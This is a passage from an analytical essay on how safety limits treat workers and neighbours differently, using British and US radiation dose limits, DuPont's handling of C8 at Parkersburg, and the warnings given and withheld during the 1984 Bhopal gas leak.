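| Britain, 2017 regulations | 20 mSv (1 in 1,000) | 1 mSv (1 in 20,000) | 20 |
| United States | 50 mSv (1 in 400) | 1 mSv (1 in 20,000) | 50 |

Britain's present limit for workers corresponds to exactly the 1 in 1,000 risk that HSE regards as just tolerable, while the American limit allows two and a half times as much. The ratios between worker and public limits, which are 10, 20 and 50, suggest that a factor of ten isn't special. Few workers come close to the limits. The average dose at British nuclear power stations was about 1 mSv a year in 1992, and any cancers it caused would mostly appear decades later.

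Doses stay low partly because firms have to reduce them even when they are already below the legal limit. In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed to drop this roughly fifty-year-old requirement. Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, reports that the new rule would also let some workers receive higher doses in special circumstances. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, told him that the requirement had been a fair idea but pushed companies into ever stricter measures, and that people disagree about what is reasonable. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026), points out that the Commission still accepts the model in which any dose can do harm. Under that model, a dose just under the limit is almost as dangerous as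 one at the limit. A firm that only has to meet the limit could leave out a precaution that would save lives at little cost.

### Whether workers agree to the extra risk

HSE gave two reasons for setting lower radiation dose limits for the public than for workers. Workers know about the risks they run and "have some choices in the matter", whereas the public cannot choose. The public also includes people who are especially susceptible to radiation. HSE used the same reasons to justify limiting the risk of death to 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, but the second reason doesn't support that gap. If radiation harms a child more easily than an adult, the child needs a lower dose limit to face the same risk of death. A limit on the risk of death already accounts for that difference, so the tenfold gap depends mostly on choice.

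Holmes, an HSE official writing in a personal capacity, says in *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* that people may willingly take high risks but are far less tolerant of risks that others impose on them. This helps to explain why a regulator would be strict on the public's behalf, but it doesn't show that workers chose their own risks freely.

Many workers take dangerous jobs because they need the money. This is awkward for HSE, which based the workers' limit on the risks that miners, roofers and offshore oil workers already put up with. If they did so because they had no better option, HSE is treating their lack of options as consent. Hansson worried similarly about societies that impose their dangerous work on a lower class.

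The best reply is that taking away an option doesn't help a worker who has few. A diver who would rather have a dangerous job than none might well object to a limit of 1 in 10,000. But often the employer could make the job safer instead of abolishing it, and the cost test is meant to make it do so. A lower limit would also affect fewer jobs than one might expect, since even farming and construction had average death rates below 1 in 10,000 by 2000.

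Pay is a weaker justification than it looks. HSE calculated that cutting a risk by 1 in 100,000 was worth about £10 to an average person. At that rate, the extra 9 in 10,000 that a worker may bear each year would be worth £900. The framework doesn't require employers to pay this, and poorer people would probably accept less because they need the money more. A dangerous job may therefore pay little because the people who take it need the money, and that need also makes their consent doubtful.

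Training does not justify a higher limit either, because the limit applies to the risk that remains after training. Monitoring is a better reason, though it applies to radiation and not to explosions. Radiation workers wear dosemeters and can inspect their own records, and under the guidance HSE described in 1992, a dose of 75 mSv in five years triggered an investigation. The doses that neighbours receive are too small to distinguish from natural radiation, so regulators have to estimate them and should leave a wider margin for error.

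British law restricts some risks at work even for adults who consent to them. In 2001 the rules on lead barred women of reproductive capacity, and anyone under 18, from certain smelting and battery work, even if they wanted the job. The limit of 1 in 1,000 also applies to workers who would accept a higher risk.

Allowing workers somewhat more risk than the public seems fair when they know the danger and could find other work. There is little case for allowing them ten times as much, and almost none when the employer has kept the danger secret. Staff who don't know about a risk haven't chosen it any more than the neighbours have, so their limit should be at least as strict as the public's.

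### When limits become targets

Engineers have a more practical complaint, that firms often make mistakes when they turn the limit into a target for one accident scenario (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018, *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*). The limit covers a person's total risk from all the hazards at a site. If a worker faces ten possible accidents and the firm allows each a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing him, his total risk is about 1 in 100. The usual remedy is to make the target for each scenario ten times stricter.

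Averages can hide the people most at risk. Stanley and colleagues, who are engineering consultants, describe an accident that would kill six of a site's 30 operators, who work in shifts, and four of its eight maintenance technicians. If the accident happens, a technician has a 50% chance of being killed and an operator 20%, even though more operators would die. Misjudging who is most at risk can leave people without enough protection, or make a firm pay for safety equipment it doesn't need.

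The British government complains that safety targets in the nuclear industry have become too strict. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) found that guidance had become prescriptive and was pushing risks far below everyday levels. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the government objected in particular to a target of 0.02 mSv a year for the public, when the average person in Britain receives 2.6 mSv from all sources. At 5 in 100,000 per millisievert, 0.02 mSv is a risk of 1 in a million, which is where the broadly acceptable region begins. Firms now feel they must reach the level at which a regulator would normally stop asking for improvements. That can waste a lot of money, but the comparison with everyday radiation is a weak argument, because people do not choose that exposure either.

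The government is keeping the legal dose limits and HSE's framework, but it plans to define gross disproportion in law for the nuclear industry. It also asked an expert panel to clarify the framework's terms. At the end of September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that some of the promised clarifications on risk were more than 90 days late.

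The law firm Burges Salmon wants to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate, and says the taskforce recommended essentially the same test. The government says any change will keep the present level of protection for workers and the public. That would be hard if the new test required firms to spend only as much as the benefits are worth. The firm in the example would then have to spend at most £2 million a year to protect its neighbours, instead of up to £20 million, and at most £200,000 to protect its workers, instead of up to £600,000.

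## DuPont and C8, when workers were moved and neighbours were not told

From 1951 DuPont used a soap-like chemical called C8 to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. Its full name is ammonium perfluorooctanoate, and in water it turns into perfluorooctanoic acid, or PFOA. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated C8's half-life in people at about 4.4 years, so about a fifth of a dose remains in the body after ten years. The plant released C8 into the air and the Ohio River and sent some to landfills.

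In March 1981 DuPont learned that C8 might cause birth defects, and within twelve days it was moving female workers away from the chemical. In 1984 it found C8 in its neighbours' tap water, but one of the two local water suppliers did not hear of this for seventeen years.

### The transfer of April 1981

In 1978, 3M, which supplied the C8, told DuPont that fluorine compounds were building up in the blood of 3M's workers. DuPont told its own staff and began testing them. On 20 March 1981, 3M reported that pregnant rats dosed with C8 by stomach tube had fetuses with abnormal eye lenses. Five days later, DuPont's medical director, Karrh (1981), wrote in *Ammonium Perfluorooctanoate (FC-143)* that the finding was probably valid. He counted about 50 women at the plant who might come into contact with C8, including three who were pregnant and two who probably were. Two DuPont scientists visited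 3M and agreed that C8 had probably caused the defects.

DuPont then told more and more people. The table draws on DuPont's *Time Line for C-8 Control Program* (1981) and the notices attached to it. The last row comes from the Environmental Working Group (EWG, 2003), which campaigned for EPA to act against DuPont.

| Date | Who heard | What DuPont told them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 1981 | Staff | C8 caused birth defects in rats, and all women would leave areas where they might come into contact with it |
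| 1–3 April | Customers | The rat results, and that they need not change anything if they followed the handling guide |
| Mid-April | Women who had worked with C8 | Two colleagues' children reportedly had birth defects, and women with raised blood levels should see a doctor before planning a pregnancy |
| Early May | Local obstetricians | The rat results, and that it might be prudent for some exposed employees to delay pregnancy |
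| 9 June | A waste contractor and West Virginia's air and water regulators | The rat results, and how much C8 was in the waste or emissions they dealt with |
| 2001 | Little Hocking Water Association, Ohio | C8 was in its water |

DuPont was less secretive in 1981 than some later accounts suggest. Time's *Companies Knew the Dangers of PFAS 'Forever Chemicals'—and Kept Them Secret* reports that the women got little explanation and did not hear about the children with birth defects. In its notices, however, DuPont gave them the reason for the move on 1 April and told them about two such children later that month. By 8 April the national press had reported the transfer, in The New York Times' *50 Women Workers Shifted By Du Pont to Avoid Peril* (1981). EPA's regional office also received the letter to the state's water regulator. But the letters to regulators left out the two children and said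 that people had used C8 for decades without apparent ill effects.

The women kept their rate of pay and the holidays they had booked. From 12 April, DuPont let those who could not have children return if the plant's doctor approved. Four women then chose to be sterilised, although the doctor had strongly advised against doing so for the sake of a job and DuPont had assured them that their pay and seniority were safe. Afterwards they could return to their old work or take another job at the same pay. A rule that lets a woman keep her job only if she is infertile puts pressure on her even when the firm advises against surgery. In 1991 the US Supreme Court held, in a case about a battery maker, that such rules were unlawful sex discrimination.

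Men stayed in the Teflon area. DuPont told them there was no evidence that C8 harmed male fertility, and it filled the women's places with its most junior men, who had been hired that February. In September, the DuPont engineer Thistleton (1981) reported in *Proposed Employee Blood Sampling Program* that polymerisation operators averaged about 5 parts per million (ppm) of organic fluorine in their blood, with a maximum of about 29. The women's C8 levels in May had averaged 0.92 ppm. The two tests measure slightly different things, but that doesn't explain so wide a gap. The transfer, meant to protect fetuses, did nothing for the workers with the most C8 in their blood.

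DuPont also told staff that it had no evidence of exposures high enough to harm their health, and that their families should be in no danger if they followed the hygiene rules. Internally, it was less sure. A DuPont epidemiologist proposed a study of pregnancies that would include male workers' wives, because the men might somehow be bringing C8 home. The proposal became public through Robert Bilott, the lawyer who later represented the plant's neighbours (Bilott (2003), in *TSCA Section 8(e) Reporting For PFOA*).

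### Two children out of seven

DuPont's *C-8 Program Status* (May 1981) listed five children of women who had worked with C8. One, aged four months, had an eye defect and a single nostril. Another, aged two, had an unconfirmed eye and tear-duct defect. Two more women were pregnant, and after they gave birth that summer, the count was two children with defects out of seven. Some later accounts put the total at eight children.

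The epidemiologist put the normal rate of such facial defects at about 2 in 1,000. At that rate, the chance that at least two of seven babies would have one is 1 − 0.998⁷ − 7 × 0.002 × 0.998⁶, or about 1 in 12,000.

That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it was. Counting birth defects of every kind, which occur in perhaps 3 in 100 births, raises the chance to about 1 in 60. The children were also not a random sample, because DuPont heard about both defects after the news from 3M, when the parents of an affected child had most reason to come forward. The blood tests didn't show a clear pattern. The mother of the child with one nostril had 0.048 ppm of C8 in her blood, less than any of the three mothers whose children were healthy. The mother of the other affected child had 2.5 ppm, more than any of those three, but she was tested two years after the birth and had worked in the area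 only a month before she became pregnant.

Seven births could not show whether C8 was to blame, but they were a good reason to carry out the larger study. DuPont put it on hold on 22 July, before it had the results of the repeat experiments on rats. Karrh explained why in sworn testimony in 2004, according to a news report reposted by the law firm Beasley Allen. He said there was a lot else going on and DuPont could always come back to the study. A colleague had looked into the two cases and satisfied him that they were unrelated to the workplace, but the colleague wrote no report and Karrh could not recall how he had reached that view.

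The repeat experiments found no eye defects. DuPont and 3M concluded that 3M's way of preparing the eye tissue had produced the original result, and in March 1982 DuPont let all women return. According to a DuPont memo that Bilott quotes, a few EPA officials found it hard to understand how a strong result that had increased with the dose could later turn out negative.

### C8 in the tap water

In November 1982 DuPont was considering equipment to clean the exhaust from its Teflon dryers. Karrh (1982), in *Scrubbing of Fine Powder Dryer Exhausts*, recommended practical steps to cut exposure, partly because there was "obviously great potential" for C8 to reach the local community. He thought the low levels employees were exposed to did no lasting harm, but he noted how little anyone knew about long-term exposure.

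DuPont tested local tap water for C8 in the spring of 1984. It found up to 1.5 parts per billion in Lubeck, West Virginia, and 0.6 to 0.8 in Little Hocking, across the river in Ohio. On 22 May, managers met at headquarters to discuss whether to keep working on ways to eliminate emissions. Schmid (1984), in *C-8 Meeting Summary*, recorded a consensus that low-level exposure was not a health hazard, and that the deciding issues would be "corporate image, and corporate liability". The managers considered only the extra liability from then on, since DuPont was "already liable for the past 32 years of operation".

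One option, burning the C8 out of the exhaust, would have cost about $1 million a year to run, or 15 cents per pound of product. Schmid wrote that none of the options was attractive to the business that made the powder, although the costs were small for the company as a whole. He expected DuPont to eliminate the emissions eventually. Meanwhile, the plant's expansion was due to raise airborne C8 emissions from 16,000 to 25,200 pounds a year.

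If the managers honestly believed that low doses were harmless, their reluctance to spend the money is easier to defend than their silence. Telling two water suppliers would have cost almost nothing and would have let them judge the risk for themselves.

DuPont's position became harder to defend in 1991, when a company committee set a guideline of 1 ppb for C8 in community drinking water. DuPont later maintained that this guideline was provisional until February 1992. It meant such guidelines to protect even the most sensitive residents over a lifetime, and said that exceeding a guideline would not necessarily hurt anybody but that it intended to stay below. In the summer of 1991, DuPont had test results from Lubeck's wells showing C8 levels as high as 3.9 ppb.

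### The duty to report substantial risks

Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act requires firms that make, process or distribute a chemical to tell EPA immediately if they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that it presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The duty does not apply if the firm knows that EPA has already been adequately informed. Under 1978 guidance, firms had 15 working days to report and were not supposed to wait for conclusive evidence. A single birth defect could be enough to require a report if the evidence strongly implicated one chemical or a few.

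The law does not require the firm to tell the people at risk. EPA decides what to do, so neighbours are protected only if the firm reports and the agency acts.

DuPont did not need to report the rat study, because 3M already had. But EPA did not know about the children, the C8 in the umbilical-cord blood of an employee's baby, or the C8 in the tap water. It learned of the cord blood and the water from Bilott, who had first come across C8 while representing a family whose cattle had died near a DuPont landfill. He was now suing on behalf of people with contaminated water. In March 2001 he sent EPA a 951-page submission, which appears in EPA's *Prehearing Exchange* (2005).

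The EPA brought a case against DuPont over the cord blood, the water and the company's incomplete answer to a 1997 request for toxicity data (EPA, 2004). It did not charge DuPont over the children with birth defects. Karrh testified that two possible cases were not evidence of a substantial risk, and that reporting "every little thing" would defeat the law's purpose.

This argument has some merit, since a regulator can receive more weak reports than it can handle. It is less convincing for May 1981, when the only animal study available had found eye defects and DuPont had just moved 50 women because of it. DuPont could have told EPA about the children then and sent the reassuring rat studies when they arrived. It had another chance in March 1982, when it met EPA officials to discuss those studies. That month it also told EPA that C8 crossed the placenta in rats, but again left out its own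 human data.

The theoretical maximum penalty for the cord blood alone was $183.8 million, based on 5,709 days at $25,000 and 1,495 days at $27,500. EPA doubted that it would get this much. A judge who thought that the missing data had not directly disrupted EPA's work could have divided the sum by 30, leaving $6.1 million. Counting only the five years before the complaint would have left $16.6 million. EPA might have recovered nothing for the water, because an amnesty programme in the 1990s had made its own rules unclear.

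In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty, without admitting liability. EPA (2005) called it the largest civil administrative penalty in the agency's history. DuPont also promised $6.25 million for two projects, one to study whether its products break down into PFOA and another to improve chemistry teaching in local schools.

### What C8 did to the neighbours

DuPont had settled the residents' class action separately, for at least $107.6 million and up to $235 million more for medical monitoring. The money paid for an unusually large health survey. People qualified if they had drunk water from one of six affected districts for at least a year, or had worked or gone to school there. They got $400 for filling in a questionnaire and giving blood, according to *Predictors of PFOA Levels in a Community Surrounding a Chemical Plant*. *The C8 Health Project* reports that 69,030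 people took part in 2005 and 2006. Their average PFOA level (a geometric mean) was 32.9 ppb, compared with about 5 ppb for Americans generally. The first water filters were not installed until 2007.

The two sides jointly chose three epidemiologists, the C8 Science Panel, to decide which diseases had a "probable link" to C8, meaning that a link was more likely than not. The panel estimated each person's past exposure from the plant's emissions, the wind, the flow of the river and groundwater, and where the person had lived. It also followed a group of residents and plant workers. Researchers interviewed them between 2008 and 2011, and the panel checked the diseases they reported against medical records. *Design, Methods, and Population for a Study of PFOA Health Effects* (Winquist, Lally and colleagues, 2013) describes the method used for this group.

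By 2012 the panel had found probable links with six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol and high blood pressure in pregnancy. It found none with birth defects. *Status Report C8 and pregnancy outcome* (2011) found no association between C8 and miscarriage (1,443 cases) or stillbirth (106 cases). The C8 Science Panel's *Probable Link C8 Preterm and LBW birth* (2011) found none with premature birth among 10,189 pregnancies. These studies are far more informative than seven births, although they relied on estimated exposures and, for premature births, on mothers' memories. The danger that made DuPont move the women in 1981 was probably not real, at least at the levels the neighbours experienced, but C8 was dangerous in other ways.

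Under the class settlement, DuPont could not deny that C8 was capable of causing the six linked conditions in class members, though it could still dispute each person's case. David Freeman, who had developed testicular cancer after drinking the water, was one of the first to reach trial. While his case was pending, DuPont was planning to merge with Dow, and his lawyers feared that the merger might be an attempt to escape the claims, according to The Intercept's *DuPont May Dodge Toxic Lawsuits by Pulling a Disappearing Act* (2016). A jury awarded Freeman $5.6 million in 2016. The next year DuPont and Chemours, the company it had spun off to run the plant, settled about 3,550 claims for $671 million.

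The two companies then fought over who should pay for DuPont's past pollution. Chemours complained that one site in North Carolina could cost it over $200 million, although DuPont had estimated a maximum of $2 million (Claims Journal's *DuPont, Chemours Reach Agreement Over ‘Forever Chemicals’* (2021)). In 2021, they agreed to share the costs. Together with a third successor company, Corteva, they agreed in 2023 to pay $1.185 billion to American water suppliers, and in August 2025 to pay New Jersey $875 million over 25 years. Both deals cover PFAS, the wider family of chemicals to which C8 belongs.

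In 2024 EPA limited PFOA in drinking water to 0.004 ppb, 250 times stricter than DuPont's 1991 guideline. The following year it announced that it would keep the limit but planned to give water suppliers two more years, until 2031, to meet it. EPA's *2004 Complaints and 2005 Prehearing Exchange for E.I. DuPont de Nemours*, a web page last updated in July 2026, still lists exposure to PFAS among the agency's enforcement priorities.

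### Precautions for staff as evidence of foresight

EWG argued in 2003 that DuPont's precautions showed that it took the evidence seriously. DuPont transferred 50 women, tested their blood and advised them to see a doctor before getting pregnant, which a firm would do only if it thought a chemical might harm a fetus. EWG wanted to show that DuPont should have reported to EPA, but the argument also helps outsiders who sue for negligence, because they must show that the harm was foreseeable. Pregnant women also lived near the plant, and DuPont knew that its C8 was leaving the site.

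DuPont's best answer is that the neighbours received much smaller doses. The transferred women had averaged 0.92 ppm of C8 in their blood, about 28 times the neighbours' average in 2005 and 2006. DuPont's rule allowed women to work with C8 at blood levels up to 0.4 ppm, and nearly all the neighbours would have been below that. So the company could say it treated both groups alike.

But DuPont had based the 0.4 ppm limit on weak evidence, an imprecise test of office workers' blood. A better test found no detectable C8 in them, meaning less than 0.004 ppm. The company's doctors kept the old limit because they thought they knew too little to change it. DuPont also could not have relied on the neighbours' low levels in 1984, because its managers' charts listed the amount of C8 entering people's blood from the water as "unknown".

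The precautions also have to relate to the kind of injury claimed. DuPont's decision to move women of childbearing age shows that it foresaw possible harm to fetuses, but this does little to support a claim by a man with testicular cancer. Karrh's 1982 warning about the community or the 1991 drinking-water guideline would support his claim better, since these concerned neighbours directly and were not limited to pregnancy.

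DuPont's transfer of workers is stronger evidence that it should have told the neighbours than that it should have given them the same protection. In 1981 it wrote to its customers even though it thought their exposure was low and they did not need to change anything. Evidently it did not regard low doses and uncertain evidence as reasons to keep quiet, at least with customers.

However, using precautions as evidence could punish firms for being careful early. Suppose moving staff away from a suspect chemical costs $200,000, and the firm's lawyers think the move would raise its chance of losing a $20 million claim from neighbours by five percentage points. The expected cost of the move is then $1.2 million, so the firm may wait for better evidence. Workers' compensation usually prevents the staff from suing, so they can do little about the delay.

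Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence addresses a similar worry. It generally stops a claimant from proving negligence by pointing to safety measures that the firm took after the injury. Without it, a firm might hesitate to mend a broken stair because the repair could be used against it in court. The rule does not cover precautions taken before the injury, and there are good reasons not to extend it to them. A firm that protects its staff but leaves its neighbours in danger has not fixed the problem that later hurts the neighbours.

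The worry is also smaller than the example suggests if the firm acted on a written warning. If DuPont had left the women where they were, the neighbours could still have used 3M's report to show what the company knew. A precaution adds most to the outsiders' case when a firm acts on a hunch, with nothing in writing. Courts should then treat the precaution as a sign that the firm had reason to investigate or to warn others, not as an admission that the danger was real. That leaves little to fear for a firm that turns out to be wrong, as DuPont probably was about birth defects, because nobody can win damages for an injury that the chemical did not cause.

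A firm could also protect itself by warning the neighbours when it warns its staff, but the warning may prompt claims over past exposure. In 1984 DuPont's managers thought they were already liable for 32 years of exposure. Penalties for failing to report need to be large enough to outweigh that incentive to stay silent. EPA's $10.25 million penalty was less than a tenth of what DuPont paid to settle the residents' class action alone.

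## The Bhopal gas leak, where workers were warned before the city

DuPont could have warned its neighbours about C8 at almost any time for years, but at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, in central India, there were about two hours in which to warn the people nearby. On the night of 2 to 3 December 1984, the plant released around 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate (MIC), which it used to make the insecticide Sevin. MIC is a highly toxic liquid that boils at 39°C. Union Carbide India Limited ran the plant, and the American company Union Carbide owned just over half of it.

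### The night by the clock

According to the French Ministry for Sustainable Development's accident record, *Release of toxic gases in a pesticide plant* (2014), about 500 litres of water got into a tank holding 42 tonnes of MIC during the evening. The water reacted with the MIC and gave off heat. Iron from corroded metal then set off a second reaction, in which MIC molecules joined in threes and released far more heat. The rest of the liquid began to boil. Pressure in the tank rose from 0.14 to 3.8 bar, which broke a metal disc and opened the safety valve, and the gas escaped from a tall vent.

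At about 12:30 am the plant alarm sounded. Most of the 120 workers on site obeyed the order to leave and fled upwind, although the same file elsewhere implies that they ran downwind. Running across the wind would have exposed them less than running upwind. A 2.5-metre wall topped with barbed wire stood in their way, and most of the emergency exits were blocked. At about 1 am staff turned on water jets to dilute the gas, but the spray reached only 10 metres high and the gas was escaping at a height of 40 metres. The police recorded their first calls around 2 am. The public siren sounded at about 2:30 am, when some 40 tonnes had escaped and the leak was ending.

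Other accounts include an earlier public siren. *Bhopal* (Ayres and Rohatgi, 1987) reports that the control-room operator set off the toxic-gas siren at 12:50 am. After five minutes the staff silenced it outside the plant, as company procedure required, and they did not turn it back on until 2:30. *Bhopal Plant Disaster* (Peterson, 2008) puts the first sounding at about 12:40, and Chemistry World puts it at 12:50. *Beyond Belief*, a campaigners' account from the Bhopal Medical Appeal, describes separate sirens for staff and public and says the public one fell silent at once. The French file includes no early public siren, and *Impressions of Bhopal* (Macleod, 2014), a chemical engineer's account, says there was no off-site alarm at all.

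It seems most likely that the public siren sounded only briefly. The agreement between accounts is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ayres and Rohatgi took these details from an *India Today* cover story published that month, and later writers may have relied on the same reporting. In every version, the neighbours had no sustained alarm while most of the gas was escaping.

Some of them had smelled the gas long before. Anil Agarwal, who founded an Indian environmental research group and was in Bhopal straight after the leak, describes a driver, Ramnarayan Jadav, who noticed gas at about 11:30 pm but stayed where he was for at least 45 minutes because "this much gas used to leak every eighth day". People inside the plant were used to leaks too. Ayres and Rohatgi write that when a worker reported a drip at 11:45 pm, his supervisor decided to deal with it after the next tea break.

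Agarwal found that news of the leak had spread through officials, mainly to ministers and people with telephones. When the filmmaker Akshay Chitre ran out of his house at about 3 am, the neighbouring bungalows with telephones were already empty, and the state labour minister next door had gone. According to Peterson, Bhopal had some 900,000 inhabitants and about 10,000 telephones, most of them in government offices. The plant's own manager heard about the leak at 1:45 am from the city magistrate.

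### Counting the dead

Nobody knows how many people the gas killed. The authorities reported 1,754 deaths in the first three days, while Amnesty International estimated 7,000 to 10,000 for the same period, according to the Bhopal Medical Appeal. In 1990 the state government gave India's Supreme Court a list of 3,818 dead. CarbonCopy's *40 years after deadly Bhopal gas leak disaster, factory site cleaning begins* gives a more recent figure of at least 5,479 deaths.

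Estimates that include deaths in later years are much higher. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) cites reports of 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over two decades, in addition to those in the first days. Smithsonian Magazine's *The World's Deadliest Industrial Disaster Exposed 500,000 People to Toxic Gas* quotes Amnesty's total of more than 22,000, and *Long-term health and human capital effects of in utero exposure* gives a figure of up to 30,000.

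The early official counts were probably too low. A doctor at the main hospital told Agarwal that relatives had carried away between 500 and 1,000 bodies before anyone could register the deaths, and others died after fleeing to the countryside. The long-run totals are harder to judge because many survivors moved away and researchers have to separate the effects of the gas from those of poverty and ordinary lung disease.

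### Danger inside the plant

Ayres and Rohatgi report that nobody inside the plant died that night, though Union Carbide India had not looked after its workers. The French ministry lists a phosgene leak that killed one worker in December 1981, an MIC leak that poisoned about 20 in January 1982 and another phosgene leak that poisoned 25 a month later. In January 1984, toxic gas killed another person.

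In May 1982 engineers from Union Carbide in America inspected the plant. They found leaking valves, too few pressure gauges and poorly qualified staff. They also saw workers cleaning filters without inserting a metal plate to block the pipe. The Indian government's scientists later concluded that this same omission had let water into the tank, although Union Carbide blamed a saboteur. The plant's manager said he had dealt with every point in the audit.

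Meanwhile the plant was losing money. Peterson reports that each shift in the MIC unit went from three supervisors and twelve workers to one supervisor and six workers. Managers had turned off the refrigeration that kept the MIC cool. The scrubber, a tower meant to neutralise escaping gas with caustic soda, was on standby, and workers had taken apart the flare that should have burned any gas that got past the scrubber. Even in working order, this equipment would not have contained the leak, since the scrubber held enough soda for only about 3.5 tonnes of MIC. Keeping the tanks colder might have given the staff more time.

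That night the workers had the advantage of an alarm and some idea of what it meant, but very little else. The MIC supervisor couldn't find his oxygen mask because someone had taken it, and he broke his leg climbing the fence. The control-room operator stayed at his post until the following afternoon and was unharmed. The plant kept four buses for evacuating staff or residents, but nobody used them.

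Workers' families, many of whom lived in the shantytowns beside the plant, did not share this advantage. Macleod tells of Ashraf Mohammed Khan, a worker who died after an accident she dates to 1982, though he may be the man killed in the phosgene leak of December 1981. His family was still disputing the company's compensation offer when his three-year-old son, Arshad, died in the 1984 leak. Some definitions count a household like this as insiders, but it did not get the warning that workers got.

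### What a warning would have cost

Ayres and Rohatgi call turning off the outside siren the worst error of the night and think it led to hundreds of deaths. They also think a van with a loudspeaker, telling people to breathe through wet cloths, would have saved hundreds or thousands of lives. S. Varadarajan, who led the Indian government's scientists, thought almost all of those who died would have lived if they had stayed at home, closed their eyes and breathed through a wet cloth.

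"Almost all" may be too hopeful. The chemistry partly supports the advice, because MIC reacts slowly with water vapour but quickly with liquid water (*Bhopal, Dunsmuir and TRPA1*). But *Bhopal, Dunsmuir and TRPA1* also cites a model in which concentrations in the worst areas exceeded 25 parts per million, and Chemistry World reports that MIC can kill at 3 parts per million. In those areas, a damp rag might not have been enough in a hut with gaps in its walls, but it could have made a large difference further out. An express train stopped at Bhopal station, in the path of the gas, and its passengers survived, presumably because they had shut the windows against the cold.

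People could not have learned what to do from a siren. Ayres and Rohatgi note that the plant's siren sounded about 20 times a week, so people outside had no way of knowing what it meant. Many of those who woke that night ran, some in the same direction as the gas. Small children who could not keep up suffocated in the streets. A longer siren at 12:50 would have given people more time, but without instructions it might also have sent more of them outdoors. The company could have given the cheapest and most useful warning months earlier, by telling residents what to do in a leak.

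Suppose that teaching this to the 200,000 people whom the gas seriously affected had cost $1 each and would have saved 500 of them. Even if the chance of such a leak was only 1 in 100 while people still remembered the lesson, the expected saving would be five lives for $200,000, or $40,000 per life. Britain's safety regulator later valued each prevented death at about £1 million. If the assumptions were wrong by a factor of ten, the lesson would cost $400,000 per life saved, which is still well below that figure.

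Fear of panic is the usual reason given for not warning the public. Ayres and Rohatgi write that this was apparently why the company's procedure silenced the outside siren. The worry has some basis, since an evacuation can kill people, and neighbours who hear too many false alarms stop listening. If a false public alarm kills one person in the rush and a timely one saves 500, the plant should sound it whenever the chance of a disaster is above about 1 in 500. A siren that goes off 20 times a week sounds more than 4,000 times in four years. If only one of those alarms is for a disaster, sounding the public siren every time would do more harm than good under these assumptions.

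That is a reason to have a separate signal for serious leaks, not to silence every alarm after five minutes. By 12:50 am the staff could see gas pouring from the vent, and most of them were leaving. The odds by then were far higher than 1 in 500. A simple rule could have required anyone who ordered the plant evacuated to also sound the public alarm and notify the police. The employee who turned the siren off was junior, frightened and following instructions, so whoever wrote the procedure deserves most of the blame for that decision.

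Silence did not prevent panic either. People trampled each other on the roads out of Bhopal, and police in a passing van did not know which direction was safe. Peterson attributes the panic to the lack of information. According to The Week's *From the Archives*, some residents who telephoned for help reached only the superintendent of police, who told one caller to run and not to ask why.

Events two weeks later are better evidence for those who fear panic. The government decided to use up the MIC left in the plant by making it into pesticide, starting on 16 December. The chief minister, Arjun Singh, promised that there was no danger and that he would be at the plant himself. By the evening of 13 December more than 100,000 people had left the city, and some patients had abandoned their hospital beds. The operation was completed safely, so in hindsight nobody needed to leave.

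But the government had given the public conflicting messages. While Singh told people to stay, his government closed the schools for 12 days, summoned buses from across the state and offered to evacuate up to 125,000 residents. People gave more weight to these preparations than to his advice. They also had good reason to doubt the company's figures, because the plant turned out to hold nearly 24 tonnes of MIC, not the 15 that officials had announced. If officials had been candid from the start, they might have persuaded more people to stay, although that would have been difficult after 3 December.

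The state deserves a large share of the blame for two decisions that made the disaster much worse. Most of the squatters next to the plant had arrived after it opened, and in 1984 the state government made them legal owners of their plots. The authorities had also classed the plant as general industry, which let it stay close to the old city when a district 15 miles away was available for hazardous work. Union Carbide India could therefore say that it was not the only one at fault, but people who move next to a factory accept only the dangers they know about. When local lawyers and journalists warned that the plant threatened its neighbours, the company called their fears "absolutely baseless", according to *Bhopal Lives*.

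Ayres and Rohatgi offer the kinder explanation that those who wrote the siren procedure never imagined a leak of this size. That may be true, but a leak in October 1982 had already poisoned three workers and several neighbours by the French ministry's count, and the journalist Rajkumar Keswani reported that it affected thousands. The company did not need to foresee a leak of 40 tonnes of gas to see that its neighbours should know what to do in a smaller one. It may also have wanted to keep its process secret from competitors, but advice about wet cloths and wind direction would not have revealed that process.

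### What the victims received

In 1985 India passed a law that made its government the only party allowed to sue on the victims' behalf. The government first demanded $3.3 billion from Union Carbide, then settled for $470 million in 1989. Broughton reports that the sum rested partly on a disputed claim that 3,000 people had died and 102,000 had permanent disabilities. That would be about $4,500 per victim. By October 2003 the authorities had made 554,895 awards for injuries and 15,310 to survivors of the dead. Divided among all those awards, $470 million is about $820 each, before interest.

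Families of the dead received $2,200 on average. Macleod gives the award for a death as about 100,000 rupees, or $3,000, and the exchange rate probably explains the difference. She says this was five years' wages for an average earner, but it was only about three years' pay for the plant's lowest-paid full-time worker. It was still more than the 72,000 rupees the company had offered Khan's family for his death at work. Most of the injured got far less, between $300 and $500 according to the Bhopal Medical Appeal.

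Awards this small give a firm little financial reason to warn anyone. In the example above, teaching the neighbours what to do costs $200,000 and saves five expected lives. At $2,200 a death, it would cut the firm's expected compensation by $11,000, so a firm that considered only compensation would not do it. At $1 million a death, it would save the firm $5 million. Higher awards are limited too, because the harm can exceed the firm's assets. Broughton cites an estimate that compensating Bhopal's victims at the rate American courts gave asbestos victims would have cost more than the $10 billion that Union Carbide was worth and insured for.

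The Indian government went back to the Supreme Court in 2010 to ask for another $1.2 billion, and the court dismissed the claim in 2023. Also in 2010, a Bhopal court convicted former executives of Union Carbide India of causing death by negligence. It sentenced the seven who were still alive to two years in prison and released them on bail while they appealed.

### Absolute liability

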